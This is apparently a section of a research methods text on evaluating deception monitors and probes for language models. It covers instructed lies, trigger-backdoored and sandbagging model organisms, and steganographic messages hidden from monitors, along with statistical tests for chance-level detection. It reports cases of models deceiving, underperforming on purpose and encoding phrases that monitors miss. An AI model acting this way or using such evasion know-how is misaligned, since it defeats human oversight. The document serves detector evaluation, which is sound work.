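When a behaviour is too rare to find in ordinary use, evaluators can produce it by telling a model to deceive, training one to underperform, or writing the deceptive answers themselves. This usually takes far less work than reading hundreds of thousands of real outputs, and the evaluators know how each positive came about. But produced positives may differ from natural ones in ways that change their scores, so a chance-level AUROC on produced positives may not hold for natural ones.

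### Instruction and pressure

Asad and colleagues measured how often models deceive with and without an instruction to do so. They gave three open-weight models questions from three benchmarks, under five system prompts. Three of the prompts asked for a false answer, and differed in how convincing or certain the model should sound. A second model read each question, the reasoning and the answer, and flagged the responses it judged deceptive. The table gives the range of flag rates across the three models.

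| Benchmark | Falsehood not requested | Falsehood requested |
|---|---|---|
| ThoughtCrime (100 ethical dilemmas) | 0.00–0.01 | 0.64–1.00 |
| DeceptionBench (300 scenarios with conflicting incentives) | 0.11–0.57 | 0.66–0.98 |
| MASK (334 items) | 0.08–0.28 | 0.67–0.82 |

On ThoughtCrime, the models deceived almost only when told to. The other two benchmarks put the model under pressure, for example by giving it a motive to mislead, and this produced some deception without an instruction to deceive. With one response per question, Qwen3-32B gave about 607 deceptive responses across the three benchmarks when told to state a falsehood plainly. Under the neutral prompt, it gave about 231 and GPT-OSS-20B gave about 60, both fewer than the 286 needed for an equivalence test at δ = 0.05.

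Evaluators can check the label on an instructed lie by asking the same question without the instruction. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) kept a trivia question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt. They collected an honest answer and a lie to each question, about 5,000 outputs in all. But the lies came from only 64 system prompts. If lies from the same system prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the 2,500 or so lies would provide only about as much information as 200 independent ones.

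The same check works for pressure, but a wrong answer under pressure is not always an attempt to mislead. Smith and colleagues tried a scenario where the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues add that a scenario that works on one model may not work on another, so evaluators should read a sample of responses from each model they use.

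Even if instructed deception counts as deception, it differs from natural deception because the model is following instructions. Contrived scenarios may also look like tests. Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would be likely to see various system prompts in deployment, and most models rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts written by real users. Evaluators can ask a model the same question about their own scenarios, though the question itself may make the model more likely to treat them as tests.

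### Models trained to show the behaviour

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a behaviour so that they can study it. Taylor and colleagues used password-locked sandbagging models in their auditing games and required the password to raise accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. The gain also had to be significant at the 5% level on 100 questions by McNemar's test, which compares answers to the same questions under two conditions. The password could not contain any help with the task.

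A gain of exactly 10 points does not always meet the second requirement. If the password turns 15 wrong answers right and 5 right answers wrong, the exact test gives p = 0.04. If those counts are 20 and 10, the gain is the same but p = 0.10.

Published model organisms don't always behave as intended. Asad and colleagues tested models from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by open-weight models. The tested models had been trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the user's message contained a trigger: a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Asad and colleagues tested each combination of model and trigger on 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without. A combination qualified only if the model answered at least 90% of the ordinary prompts and at most 60% of the triggered ones correctly, and if enough of its confidence reports were readable.

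Only 6 of the 12 combinations qualified, and they gave 877 false answers to 1,200 triggered prompts. An evaluator who counted every triggered response as a positive would therefore have mislabelled up to 27% of them, even after excluding the models that failed the check.

It is harder to show that a trained model knows its answer is false. Two of the trigger models gave their false answers an average stated probability of about 0.85 of being true. For one of them, several confidence measures separated false answers from correct ones with AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56. The model may have learned to believe the false answers, so these results do not show that confidence reports cannot reveal lies.

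Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so they trained 13 of their own. For each one, they wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and collected responses to about 2,000 questions written to elicit it or test its limits, mixed with ordinary trivia. Another model made small corrections to the responses, which were then used for training with the system prompt removed. They kept a lie for testing only if the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise.

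They also tested whether the beliefs affected other tasks. Some of the models believed that the user was female, or male, but denied knowing. French grammar can depend on the speaker's gender, so such a model should use the matching forms when asked to translate a sentence into French. On questions like this, models built from one base model showed the trained belief 60% of the time, and models built from the other showed it 78% of the time. An earlier model trained to believe that the user was female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

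This check affects which detectors the positives can test fairly. As Cooney and colleagues point out, lies selected for being visible in the reasoning are easier to detect for a monitor that reads the reasoning. A claim that such a monitor performs at chance would therefore be harder to support on these lies than on lies the model never wrote about.

### Written examples, automated search and hidden messages

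Evaluators can also use answers that someone else has written. The DolusChat dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes the dataset as split about evenly between fabrication, omission and exaggeration. The labels follow from the background facts, so they do not depend on what any model believes.

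The drawback is that the model under study did not write these answers. This matters most for a probe, because a model's activations may differ between reading a lie and telling one. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* therefore had the model itself write a truthful and a deceptive answer to each DolusChat prompt. About 90% of prompts yielded a pair that a judge model could verify, and the answers were closer to the model's usual style than DolusChat's short ones.

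*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of deception, with a generated test set for each of 16 types, including white lies, bluffs, evasion and forged evidence. The researchers prompted the model to use that type of deception in half of each set's responses and to avoid it in the other half.

Automated search can find situations evaluators would not have thought of. One model writes a scenario, a second responds, and a judge looks for the behaviour. The first model then revises the scenario, and the process repeats. Because the search may try thousands of scenarios, it also collects some that the judge flagged by mistake. If 1% of scenarios produce the behaviour, about half the flags from a judge like the one in the earlier base-rate example would be wrong. A second check with the same accuracy but independent errors would leave about one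 false case for every 80 real ones. Searches also tend to return many variations on a successful idea, which evaluators should treat as one cluster.

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to hide short phrases in answers to ordinary questions. They collected 400 answers for each combination of model and encoding rule, and with six rules this gave 7,200 answers. A program recovered the phrase from 4,037 of them. In 706 of those, the model had encoded the phrase in a way the instructions had not specified, such as odd and even word lengths. Tailor and colleagues also ran the program's checks for these unexpected encodings on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated phrases. The checks found no matches, so false matches are probably rarer than 1 in 500.

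The other 3,163 answers may contain no message, or one that the program could not read, so counting every answer as a positive could make up to 44% of the labels wrong. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) avoided this problem in its tests of a monitor by using a program to encode random values in existing answers. Every positive then contains a message, and the same answer without the encoding serves as its negative. The tests also included a control, with the values placed conspicuously at the start of some answers. However, a program may not hide messages the way a model would.

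### Matched negatives

Positives and negatives should differ only in the behaviour and its consequences. If the evaluators also produced them in different ways, a detector's scores can reflect the production method instead of the behaviour.

*Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on lies about science or history. Its AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer of the model and reached 1.000 at some. But all the lies came from one role-play prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. As *Rift* acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognise the role-play prompt.

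A mismatch can also hide a real signal, which is the more serious error when claiming that a monitor performs at chance. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.60, so deception raises its score by 0.36 standard deviations under the normal model. If the deceptive answers in the test set are also shorter, and the monitor scores short answers 0.36 standard deviations lower, the two effects cancel and the AUROC is 0.50.

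The safest negatives are honest answers to the same prompt, as in the matched pairs that Hollinsworth and colleagues collected by sampling each question repeatedly. The prompt can matter a lot, as Asad and colleagues found when they used a model's low stated belief in its own answer as a detector. The AUROC was 0.72 to 0.88, depending on the model and benchmark, when neither class came from a prompt requesting a falsehood. It reached 0.99 when they pooled all the prompts, but they warn that the higher figure may partly reflect differences between the prompts.

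An instruction that makes a model deceive nearly every time leaves almost no matched negatives, meaning non-deceptive responses to the same instruction. GPT-OSS-20B, told to give a false answer that appeared honest, deceived on essentially every ThoughtCrime question. Qwen3-32B, told to sound as certain as possible, deceived in 64 of 100 responses, and the other 36 could serve as negatives. Evaluators should read those 36, because some may be refusals, which differ from lies in much more than honesty.

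With trained models, the negatives can be the same model's answers about something it was not trained to hide. Cooney and colleagues asked the models with a secret belief about the user's gender whether they knew the user's age or hair colour. If the claim is about whole models, the honest models need similar training, or the detector may only be detecting fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues' honest models could score at most five points below the original model on any task. They also had odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, which caused false alarms in the deception probes.

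Evaluators can check the match by using simple features as detectors. If length alone, or the presence of a particular phrase, separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.80, the match is poor. But evaluators should correct only for differences their method introduced. If natural lies are shorter than honest answers, length is a legitimate clue, and matching on it would narrow the claim to lies and honest answers of equal length.

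### From produced positives to natural ones

If a monitor is at chance on produced positives, and these are at least as easy to detect as natural ones, then it is also at chance on natural positives. Ease of detection here means the AUROC's distance from 0.5 in either direction, because scores that rank positives below negatives still distinguish the two.

Some evidence supports this premise when the produced positives are instructed lies. The detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* did much better on prompted lies than on uninstructed ones. Cooney and colleagues found a similar drop in detector performance from prompted lies to lies told by trained models.

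| Detector | AUROC on prompted lies | AUROC on lies by trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using unrelated follow-up questions | 0.93 | 0.62 |

To find the cause, they gave untrained models the system prompts that described the secret belief about gender. The first and third detectors did poorly on these lies too, so the kind of lie was at least part of the problem. The "did you lie?" probe had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that, for this probe, the training made the lies harder to detect.

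That casts doubt on the premise for model organisms. If training makes lies harder to detect, a detector could perform at chance on trained models and still work on natural deception. Taylor and colleagues say that their deliberately trained sandbaggers may be harder to detect than models that come to sandbag by accident. They add that a model reasoning about its strategy could be easier to catch, or harder if it resists.

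More generally, no order of difficulty holds for all detectors. Moustafa and colleagues trained a simple probe mainly on written lies and tested it on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. With activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 when the model tried to convince the user of something false about itself, and 0.13 when the model denied having dangerous knowledge. The AUROC of Natarajan and colleagues' baseline probe ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets, and both extremes were on datasets of produced lies.

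Other recent work reports poor transfer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes with the most data and access averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training data and below chance on other data.

Lies can be detectable even when probes trained on other lies transfer poorly to them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* reports that, on one multiple-choice dataset, the AUROC of probes trained on other lies fell to 0.47 for Mistral Small 3.1 as the training data increased. Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on half of a similar dataset, using the same model's activations after a follow-up question, and it reached 0.75 to 0.82 on the other half. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*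 (2026), a transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging. An evaluator who tests only transferred probes can therefore draw conclusions about those probes, but not about what the activations contain.

If evaluators can limit how much AUROC differs between produced and natural positives, they can subtract that limit from the margin. Suppose δ is 0.10 and they are confident that the AUROC for natural positives is at most 0.05 further from chance than the AUROC for produced ones. They can then test the produced positives with a margin of 0.05, which takes 286 positives instead of 72. But the differences in these studies are often 0.15 or more, which is larger than the whole margin. Unless they have natural positives to compare, evaluators should say in the claim how they produced the positives, for example "at chance on lies that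 we instructed the model to tell".

### How pooling hides a signal

Evaluators may combine several kinds of produced positive to try to cover natural deception. This makes the test set more varied, but a single AUROC for the whole set can be misleading.

Suppose source s supplies a share w(s) of the positives, and all sources are compared with the same negatives. Let A(s) be the probability that a positive from source s outscores a random negative. A random positive comes from source s with probability w(s), so:

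Pooled AUROC = Σ w(s) · A(s)

The pooled AUROC is therefore the weighted mean of the AUROCs for each source. If half the positives come from a source with an AUROC of 0.7 and half from one with an AUROC of 0.3, the pooled AUROC is 0.5. With 143 positives from each source and many negatives, the pooled equivalence test at δ = 0.05 would pass about three times in four under the normal model. But anyone who could distinguish the two kinds of output could reverse the scores for the second and get an AUROC of 0.7 on each.

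Moustafa and colleagues' results come close to this. The same kind of probe, trained on activations from an earlier layer, had AUROCs of 0.76, 0.40, 0.64 and 0.14 on the four datasets. The mean is 0.485, although none of the four is within 0.05 of chance.

When each source has its own negatives, pooling also compares positives from one source with negatives from another. Suppose a deception monitor is at chance within each of two sources but gives every output from the first a higher score than any from the second. If the first source supplies 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, 64% of pairs compare a positive from the first with a negative from the second, and the positive always scores higher. In another 4% the sources are reversed and the positive always scores lower. The remaining 32% compare outputs within a source and are at chance. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2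 = 0.80, although the AUROC within each source is 0.5.

A low pooled AUROC is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72 for five probes on a pool of unfamiliar deception data. A reader cannot tell from the pooled value alone whether the weakest probe has a slight signal across the whole pool or a strong one on part of it.

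One method can produce several kinds of positive. When Tailor and colleagues told Gemini 3.5 Flash to hide messages in binary, it used word lengths in some answers and the first letters of words in others. A monitor separated the word-length answers from ordinary answers by the same model with an AUROC of 0.980, and the first-letter answers with an AUROC of 0.720. The two groups covered partly different questions, so the encoding may not explain the whole difference. Evaluators should decide what counts as a source before scoring, because splitting the data afterwards lets them choose the grouping that passes.

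### A separate test for each source

Showing that a monitor is at chance on all five of an evaluator's sources requires passing five equivalence tests. With 286 positives from each source, each test has 80% power. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

For 80% joint power, each test needs power of 0.8^(1/5), or 95.6%. In the planning formula, β is then 0.044 and z(1 − β/2) is 2.017, so each source needs:

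m = (1.645 + 2.017)² / (12δ²) = 1.118/δ²

At δ = 0.05, this is about 447 positives per source. The next table gives the numbers for other cases, assuming unlimited negatives and a true AUROC of 0.5 in every source.

| Sources | Power needed for each test | Positives per source | Total positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 286 | 286 |
| 2 | 89.4% | 355 | 710 |
| 3 | 92.8% | 396 | 1,188 |
| 5 | 95.6% | 447 | 2,235 |
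| 10 | 97.8% | 516 | 5,160 |
| 16 | 98.6% | 562 | 8,992 |

The tests may not be independent, for instance because they share negatives. Giving each of the five tests 96% power guarantees at least 80% joint power however the tests depend on each other, and requires only about 456 positives per source.

The claim that the AUROC is within the margin for all five sources can be tested at the 5% level for each source. If the claim is false, the AUROC is outside the margin for at least one source, and that source's test passes at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other four tests to pass as well can only make a false claim less likely. Researchers who run several tests often use a stricter significance level for each, but correcting to 1% per test here would raise the requirement from 447 to about 629 positives per source for no benefit.

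Evaluators need to correct for multiple tests if they plan to report whichever sources pass. If a monitor's true AUROC is 0.55 on all five sources, the chance that at least one test passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Testing each source at the 1% level keeps that chance below 5%.

Existing datasets are often too small for separate tests. Natarajan and colleagues used ten, none of which is large enough for δ = 0.05. With 80% power, one with 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses could support a margin of about 0.23, and one with 163 honest and 397 deceptive responses could support about 0.08. Evaluators who can produce 1,000 positives could test two sources at δ = 0.05, but not three, so they should choose the two that most resemble the deception that worries them.

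## What a few dozen positives can support

Many evaluators have 20 or 50 positives and no quick way to get more. They can turn the planning formula round to find the narrowest margin that their test has a good chance of meeting. With unlimited negatives and 80% power, it is:

δ = 2.926 / √(12m) = 0.845 / √m

The 90% interval extends 1.645/√(12m), or 0.475/√m, on each side of the estimate, so no estimate can pass the equivalence test if the margin is smaller than this half-width.

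| Positives | No estimate passes below this margin | Margin with 80% power | Positives caught at a 10% false-positive rate by a detector at the upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.27 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.106 | 0.19 | 28% |
| 30 | 0.087 | 0.15 | 24% |
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.12 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.08 | 16% |

The last column uses the normal model and the margin that gives 80% power. Guessing would catch 10% of deceptive answers, so passing a test with 10 positives and a margin of 0.27 does not rule out a monitor that catches four times as many. With fewer than about 91 positives, no estimate can pass at δ = 0.05.

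These margins are best cases. If the evaluators have only as many negatives as positives, 20 of each support a margin of 0.27 instead of 0.19. If positives share prompts, the first column refers to the effective number of positives, not the raw count.

### Intervals for small samples

The table is based on a known standard error, but evaluators usually estimate it from the same few positives. With 10 positives and plenty of negatives, DeLong's estimate is typically off by about 14%. Using a t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom accounts for this uncertainty and raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.83 for 10 positives and 1.73 for 20. By the same approximation, a nominal 90% interval that uses 1.645 contains the true AUROC about 87% of the time with 10 positives and 88% with 20. A percentile bootstrap interval contains it slightly less often, about 85% of the time with 10 positives,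 because resampling a small set understates its variance.

Pauly, Asendorf and Konietschke (2014), in *Permutation Tests and Confidence Intervals for the Area Under the ROC-Curve*, compared confidence intervals for AUROC in simulations with 5 to 50 outputs per class and four score distributions. Intervals based on the normal distribution were too narrow with 10 or fewer outputs per class, and still tended to be with about 20. Using a t-distribution helped, but not enough in the smallest samples. Intervals computed on a logit scale, which keeps both limits between 0 and 1, were too wide with five outputs per class. They contained the true value almost every time, so an equivalence test based on them would lose power.

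The studentized permutation interval came closest to its stated coverage, even with five outputs per class. For a 90% interval, the steps are:

1. Pool the scores of both classes and shuffle the labels.
2. Compute the AUROC of the shuffled set, subtract 0.5, and divide by the standard error estimated from that same shuffled set.
3. Repeat about 10,000 times and find the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results.
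4. Multiply each percentile by the standard error of the real data, and subtract both products from the real AUROC to get the two limits.

"Studentized" refers to the division in step 2. Shuffling gives both classes the same score distribution, but an equivalence test also has to work when the real distributions differ, possibly in variance too. Pauly and colleagues proved that, after the division, the shuffled results approach a standard normal distribution whatever the true AUROC is. Their R package, nparcomp, computes the interval.

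Correcting for an estimated standard error matters less than the shortage of positives. It raises the equivalence margin that gives 80% power from 0.27 to about 0.29 with 10 positives, and from 0.19 to 0.20 with 20. With 50 or more positives and many negatives, DeLong's interval is good enough.

None of these methods protects against a sample whose few positives happen to have placement values close to 0.5. Three positives with placement values of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52 have a DeLong standard error of 0.009, so the 90% interval runs from 0.489 to 0.518 and the test passes at δ = 0.05. The chance-level formula gives a standard error of 0.167 for three positives. Evaluators with very few positives should use the larger of the two standard errors.

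### Cross-validation and reused positives

Evaluators who train their own probe have to use some of their positives for training. If they have 40 and train on 20, only the other 20 are left for the test, and the smallest equivalence margin that gives 80% power rises from 0.13 to 0.19.

Testing on the training positives does not solve the shortage of positives. Language models have thousands of activations per layer, so a linear probe can usually separate 100 outputs perfectly even if their labels are random. Positives used to make smaller choices about the detector also inflate the AUROC if they are reused for testing. If a detector is at chance and the evaluators reverse its scores whenever that improves the AUROC on their 20 positives, the AUROC on those positives will average 0.55 instead of 0.5.

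Cross-validation is the usual compromise. The evaluators split the data into parts (folds), train on all but one, score the one left out, and repeat until every output has a score from a model that did not train on it. Forty positives then count as at most 40 in the test. But a single AUROC computed from the pooled scores of all folds can fall well below 0.5 when there is no signal.

Suppose a dataset has 20 deceptive answers and 80 honest ones, and each answer is scored by a model trained on the other 99. If the text contains no useful signal, the model predicts the share of deceptive answers in its training data. That share is 19/99 when the answer left out is deceptive and 20/99 when it is honest, so every deceptive answer scores lower than every honest one and the AUROC is 0. With ten random folds of ten answers, the average AUROC would be about 0.30, because folds with more deceptive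 answers leave fewer for training.

Real models also respond to irrelevant features, which hides part of this effect. Leaving out a positive instead of a negative lowers the predicted log-odds by about 1/m + 1/n, or 0.06 here. If irrelevant features spread the predictions with a standard deviation of 0.1, the leave-one-out AUROC is about 0.33, and if the standard deviation is 0.5, it is about 0.46. With 500 positives and 2,000 negatives, the shift is only 0.0025, so the bias mostly affects small samples and heavily regularised models. It can cancel a real signal and leave an AUROC near 0.5, which could falsely support a claim of chance-level performance.

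The remedy is to compute the AUROC within each fold, where one model scores both classes, and average the results. Without a signal, the expected value is then exactly 0.5. Minus used this method in her simulations of suicide prediction. But every fold needs at least one positive, and when she assigned visits to folds at random, some folds in the smallest datasets had none and she had to exclude them. With 23 positives and ten folds, random assignment would leave at least one fold without a positive about 65% of the time. Spreading the positives evenly over the folds avoids this. She also repeated the cross-validation ten times with different splits in her two smallest dataset sizes, which makes the result depend less on any one split but adds no positives.

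Evaluators can check the whole procedure by shuffling the labels and running it again many times. If the resulting AUROCs do not centre on 0.5, the procedure is biased. Asad and colleagues ran this check on probes that read a model's activations while it judged whether a response was deceptive. With shuffled labels, 95% of AUROCs were below about 0.54, while those with the real labels were at least 0.90.

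Even an unbiased cross-validated AUROC measures how well a procedure for training probes works, rather than one fixed detector. If it is near 0.5, the activations may contain no signal, or there may have been too few positives for the probes to learn from.

### Published results read by the equivalence rule

Most papers report 95% intervals. Multiplying the distance from the estimate to each limit by 0.84 (1.645/1.960) gives an approximate 90% interval. The smallest margin that the result supports is the distance from 0.5 to whichever limit of the 90% interval is further away.

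| Source | Detector | Positives / negatives | AUROC | 90% interval | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailor and colleagues | Monitor, messages in alternate sentences | 400 / 400 | 0.483 | 0.451–0.515 | 0.049 |
| Tailor and colleagues | Monitor, messages in every sentence | 400 / 400 | 0.218 | 0.193–0.243 | 0.31 |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | Deception probe | 398 / 398 | 0.571 | 0.537–0.605 | 0.105 |
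| Asad and colleagues | Low commitment, false answers | 188 / 194 | 0.50 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.05 |
| Asad and colleagues | Low commitment, flagged answers | 33 / 353 | 0.50 | 0.42–0.58 | 0.08 |

The first row is the best candidate for a chance-level claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 hid short phrases in the first letters of alternate sentences, and the same model, acting as the monitor, rated answers for suspiciousness from 0 to 10. The result passes the equivalence test at δ = 0.05 by about 0.001 and fails at δ = 0.04. It passes at 0.05 only with the bootstrap interval, which is slightly narrower than the interval from the formula for continuous scores, probably because many ratings were tied. The formula gives a lower limit of 0.449, so the test fails.

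The result also depends on the labels, because a program using the assigned rule could read the intended phrase in only about 66% of these answers. If the rest contained no message and scored like ordinary answers, the corrected margin would be 0.033 and the test would fail clearly. The claim is safer if it covers all answers the model wrote when told to hide a message, whether or not it succeeded. Tailor and colleagues do not claim chance-level performance. This result is one of 48 combinations of model and rule, so anyone who searched all 48 for a pass would need to correct for the search.

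The second row comes from GPT-5.4-mini, which hid phrases in the first letters of successive sentences. The monitor rated these answers less suspicious than ordinary ones, and reversing its ratings gives an AUROC of 0.782. Seven of the 48 combinations had AUROCs between 0.218 and 0.359. Tailor and colleagues warn that values below 0.5 do not by themselves establish that messages are undetectable. Under the two-sided rule, values this far below 0.5 show that the ratings separate the two classes well. The hidden messages may not be the cause of this separation, because the ordinary answers were not matched to the same questions and the prompt for hiding a message also included an instruction to make the answer look normal.

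The deception probe in the third row also differs from chance, since its 95% interval, 0.53 to 0.61, excludes 0.5. Its 90% interval extends slightly beyond even a margin of 0.10. The pooled figure combines two sources with very different results. The AUROC was 0.818 on 27 pairs in which the same answer was honest under one system prompt and deceptive under another, and 0.554 on 371 pairs of role-played answers with different wording. Only the second result would pass an equivalence test at δ = 0.10, and neither would pass at 0.05.

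The last two rows concern one of the trigger models that Asad and colleagues tested, a version of Qwen2.5-72B with a female name as the trigger. They compared its false answers with its correct ones, then the answers that a judge flagged as deceptive with all the others. They describe three confidence measures as at chance because every 95% interval contains 0.5, which is again reasoning from non-significance. "Commitment", how firmly the model says it could defend an answer, had an AUROC of 0.50 in both comparisons, but the 33 flagged answers support a much weaker claim than the 188 false ones. For the same 33, a measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.55 and a 90% interval from 0.46 to 0.64, which supports no equivalence margin below 0.14.

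In their main monitoring analysis, Asad and colleagues report an AUROC once each class has at least ten responses. With ten in each class, an estimate of exactly 0.50 has a 90% interval from about 0.28 to 0.72, and an equivalence test needs a margin of 0.39 to reach 80% power. Even with 200 negatives, ten positives give an interval from 0.35 to 0.65, which is too wide to conclude that performance is at chance.

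Small groups can be much better at showing that a detector works than at showing that it performs at chance. Tailor and colleagues found 14 answers in which the first characters of the words spelled out an encoded message. The monitor rated every one of them as more suspicious than any of the 14 ordinary answers in the comparison. If the ratings carried no information and the answers were independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 40 million. Even with an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the same 28 answers could not have supported a claim of chance-level performance with a margin below 0.18.

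A score that fails to beat randomly chosen directions can also be mistaken for a score at chance. Asad and colleagues tested whether the activation pattern their probes used to recognise deception was also present while the model wrote deceptive responses. The probes that had seen only final answers ranked the deceptive response above the honest one in 66% to 69% of pairs. But 5% of randomly chosen directions in the activations scored above 73% for one model and 82% for the other, so the researchers did not claim that recognition was active during writing. That conclusion is about the probes' specific direction. With 863 and 1,133 pairs, the probes' scores were plainly above chance, and one likely reason is that the averaged activations also track response length.

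### What to report when the test cannot pass

Evaluators whose test cannot pass should still publish the result, with three figures: the 90% interval, the smallest margin it supports, and the number of positives they still need. For the monitor with 20 deceptive answers and a planned margin of 0.05, they could write:

> The AUROC was 0.52 (90% interval 0.41 to 0.63). The data rule out an AUROC more than 0.13 from chance, but they can't show that it is within our planned margin of 0.05. Showing that would take about 266 more deceptive answers.

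The last number assumes a true AUROC of exactly 0.50, and would be about twice as large if the true AUROC were 0.52. The evaluators should not present 0.13 as a planned margin, because they found it after seeing the data.

A small sample may still be enough to show that a monitor is too weak to deploy. The upper limit of 0.63 rules out an AUROC of 0.70, at which the monitor would catch about 30% of deceptive answers at a 10% false-positive rate. If nobody would deploy a monitor weaker than that, 20 positives are enough to reject this one. When only the upper limit matters, 80% power with m positives requires a threshold at least 0.72/√m above 0.5. That distance is 0.16 for 20 positives and 0.10 for 50. Evaluators should choose the threshold in advance and report that "the AUROC is below 0.70", not that "the monitor is at chance".

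Teams should also publish each positive's placement value and the prompt it came from. Four teams testing the same detector on the same kind of output, with 75 independent positives each, would together have enough positives for δ = 0.05, although none could pass alone.

### How much a Bayesian analysis depends on its prior

A Bayesian analysis always gives a probability that the true AUROC lies within the margin, even when there are too few positives for an equivalence test to pass. It calculates this probability by combining the data with a prior, meaning how plausible each AUROC seemed before the test. With few positives, the result can depend mostly on the prior.

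The table shows the probability, under a normal approximation, that the AUROC is within 0.05 of chance. Both samples have an estimated AUROC of 0.52 and 5,000 negatives.

| Prior for the AUROC | Before the data | After 20 positives | After 286 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values from 0 to 1 equally likely | 10% | 54% | 96% |
| Normal around 0.5, standard deviation 0.10 | 38% | 63% | 96% |
| Normal around 0.5, standard deviation 0.05 | 68% | 79% | 97% |
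| Normal around 0.5, standard deviation 0.03 | 90% | 93% | 99% |

The four priors lead to nearly the same posterior probability after 286 positives, but after only 20 the posterior ranges from 54% to 93%, and the 93% comes from an evaluator whose prior was already 90%.

The Bayes factor, the amount by which the data multiply the odds, also depends on the prior. For the 20 positives it is about 10 with the first prior and 1.4 with the last. The first value is near the usual threshold of 10 for strong evidence, but mainly because the data rule out AUROCs such as 0.2 and 0.9, which were as likely as 0.5 under that prior.

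A narrow prior is reasonable if it comes from evidence such as earlier tests of the same detector on similar outputs. Results from other kinds of deception are a poor basis for one. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.05 puts 95% of its weight between 0.40 and 0.60, but the AUROC of Natarajan and colleagues' baseline probe varied between datasets by far more than that range. Evaluators who use a Bayesian analysis should show the probability before and after the data, under both their own prior and one that a sceptical reader would accept. If the probability under the sceptic's prior stays near 60%, they need more positives.
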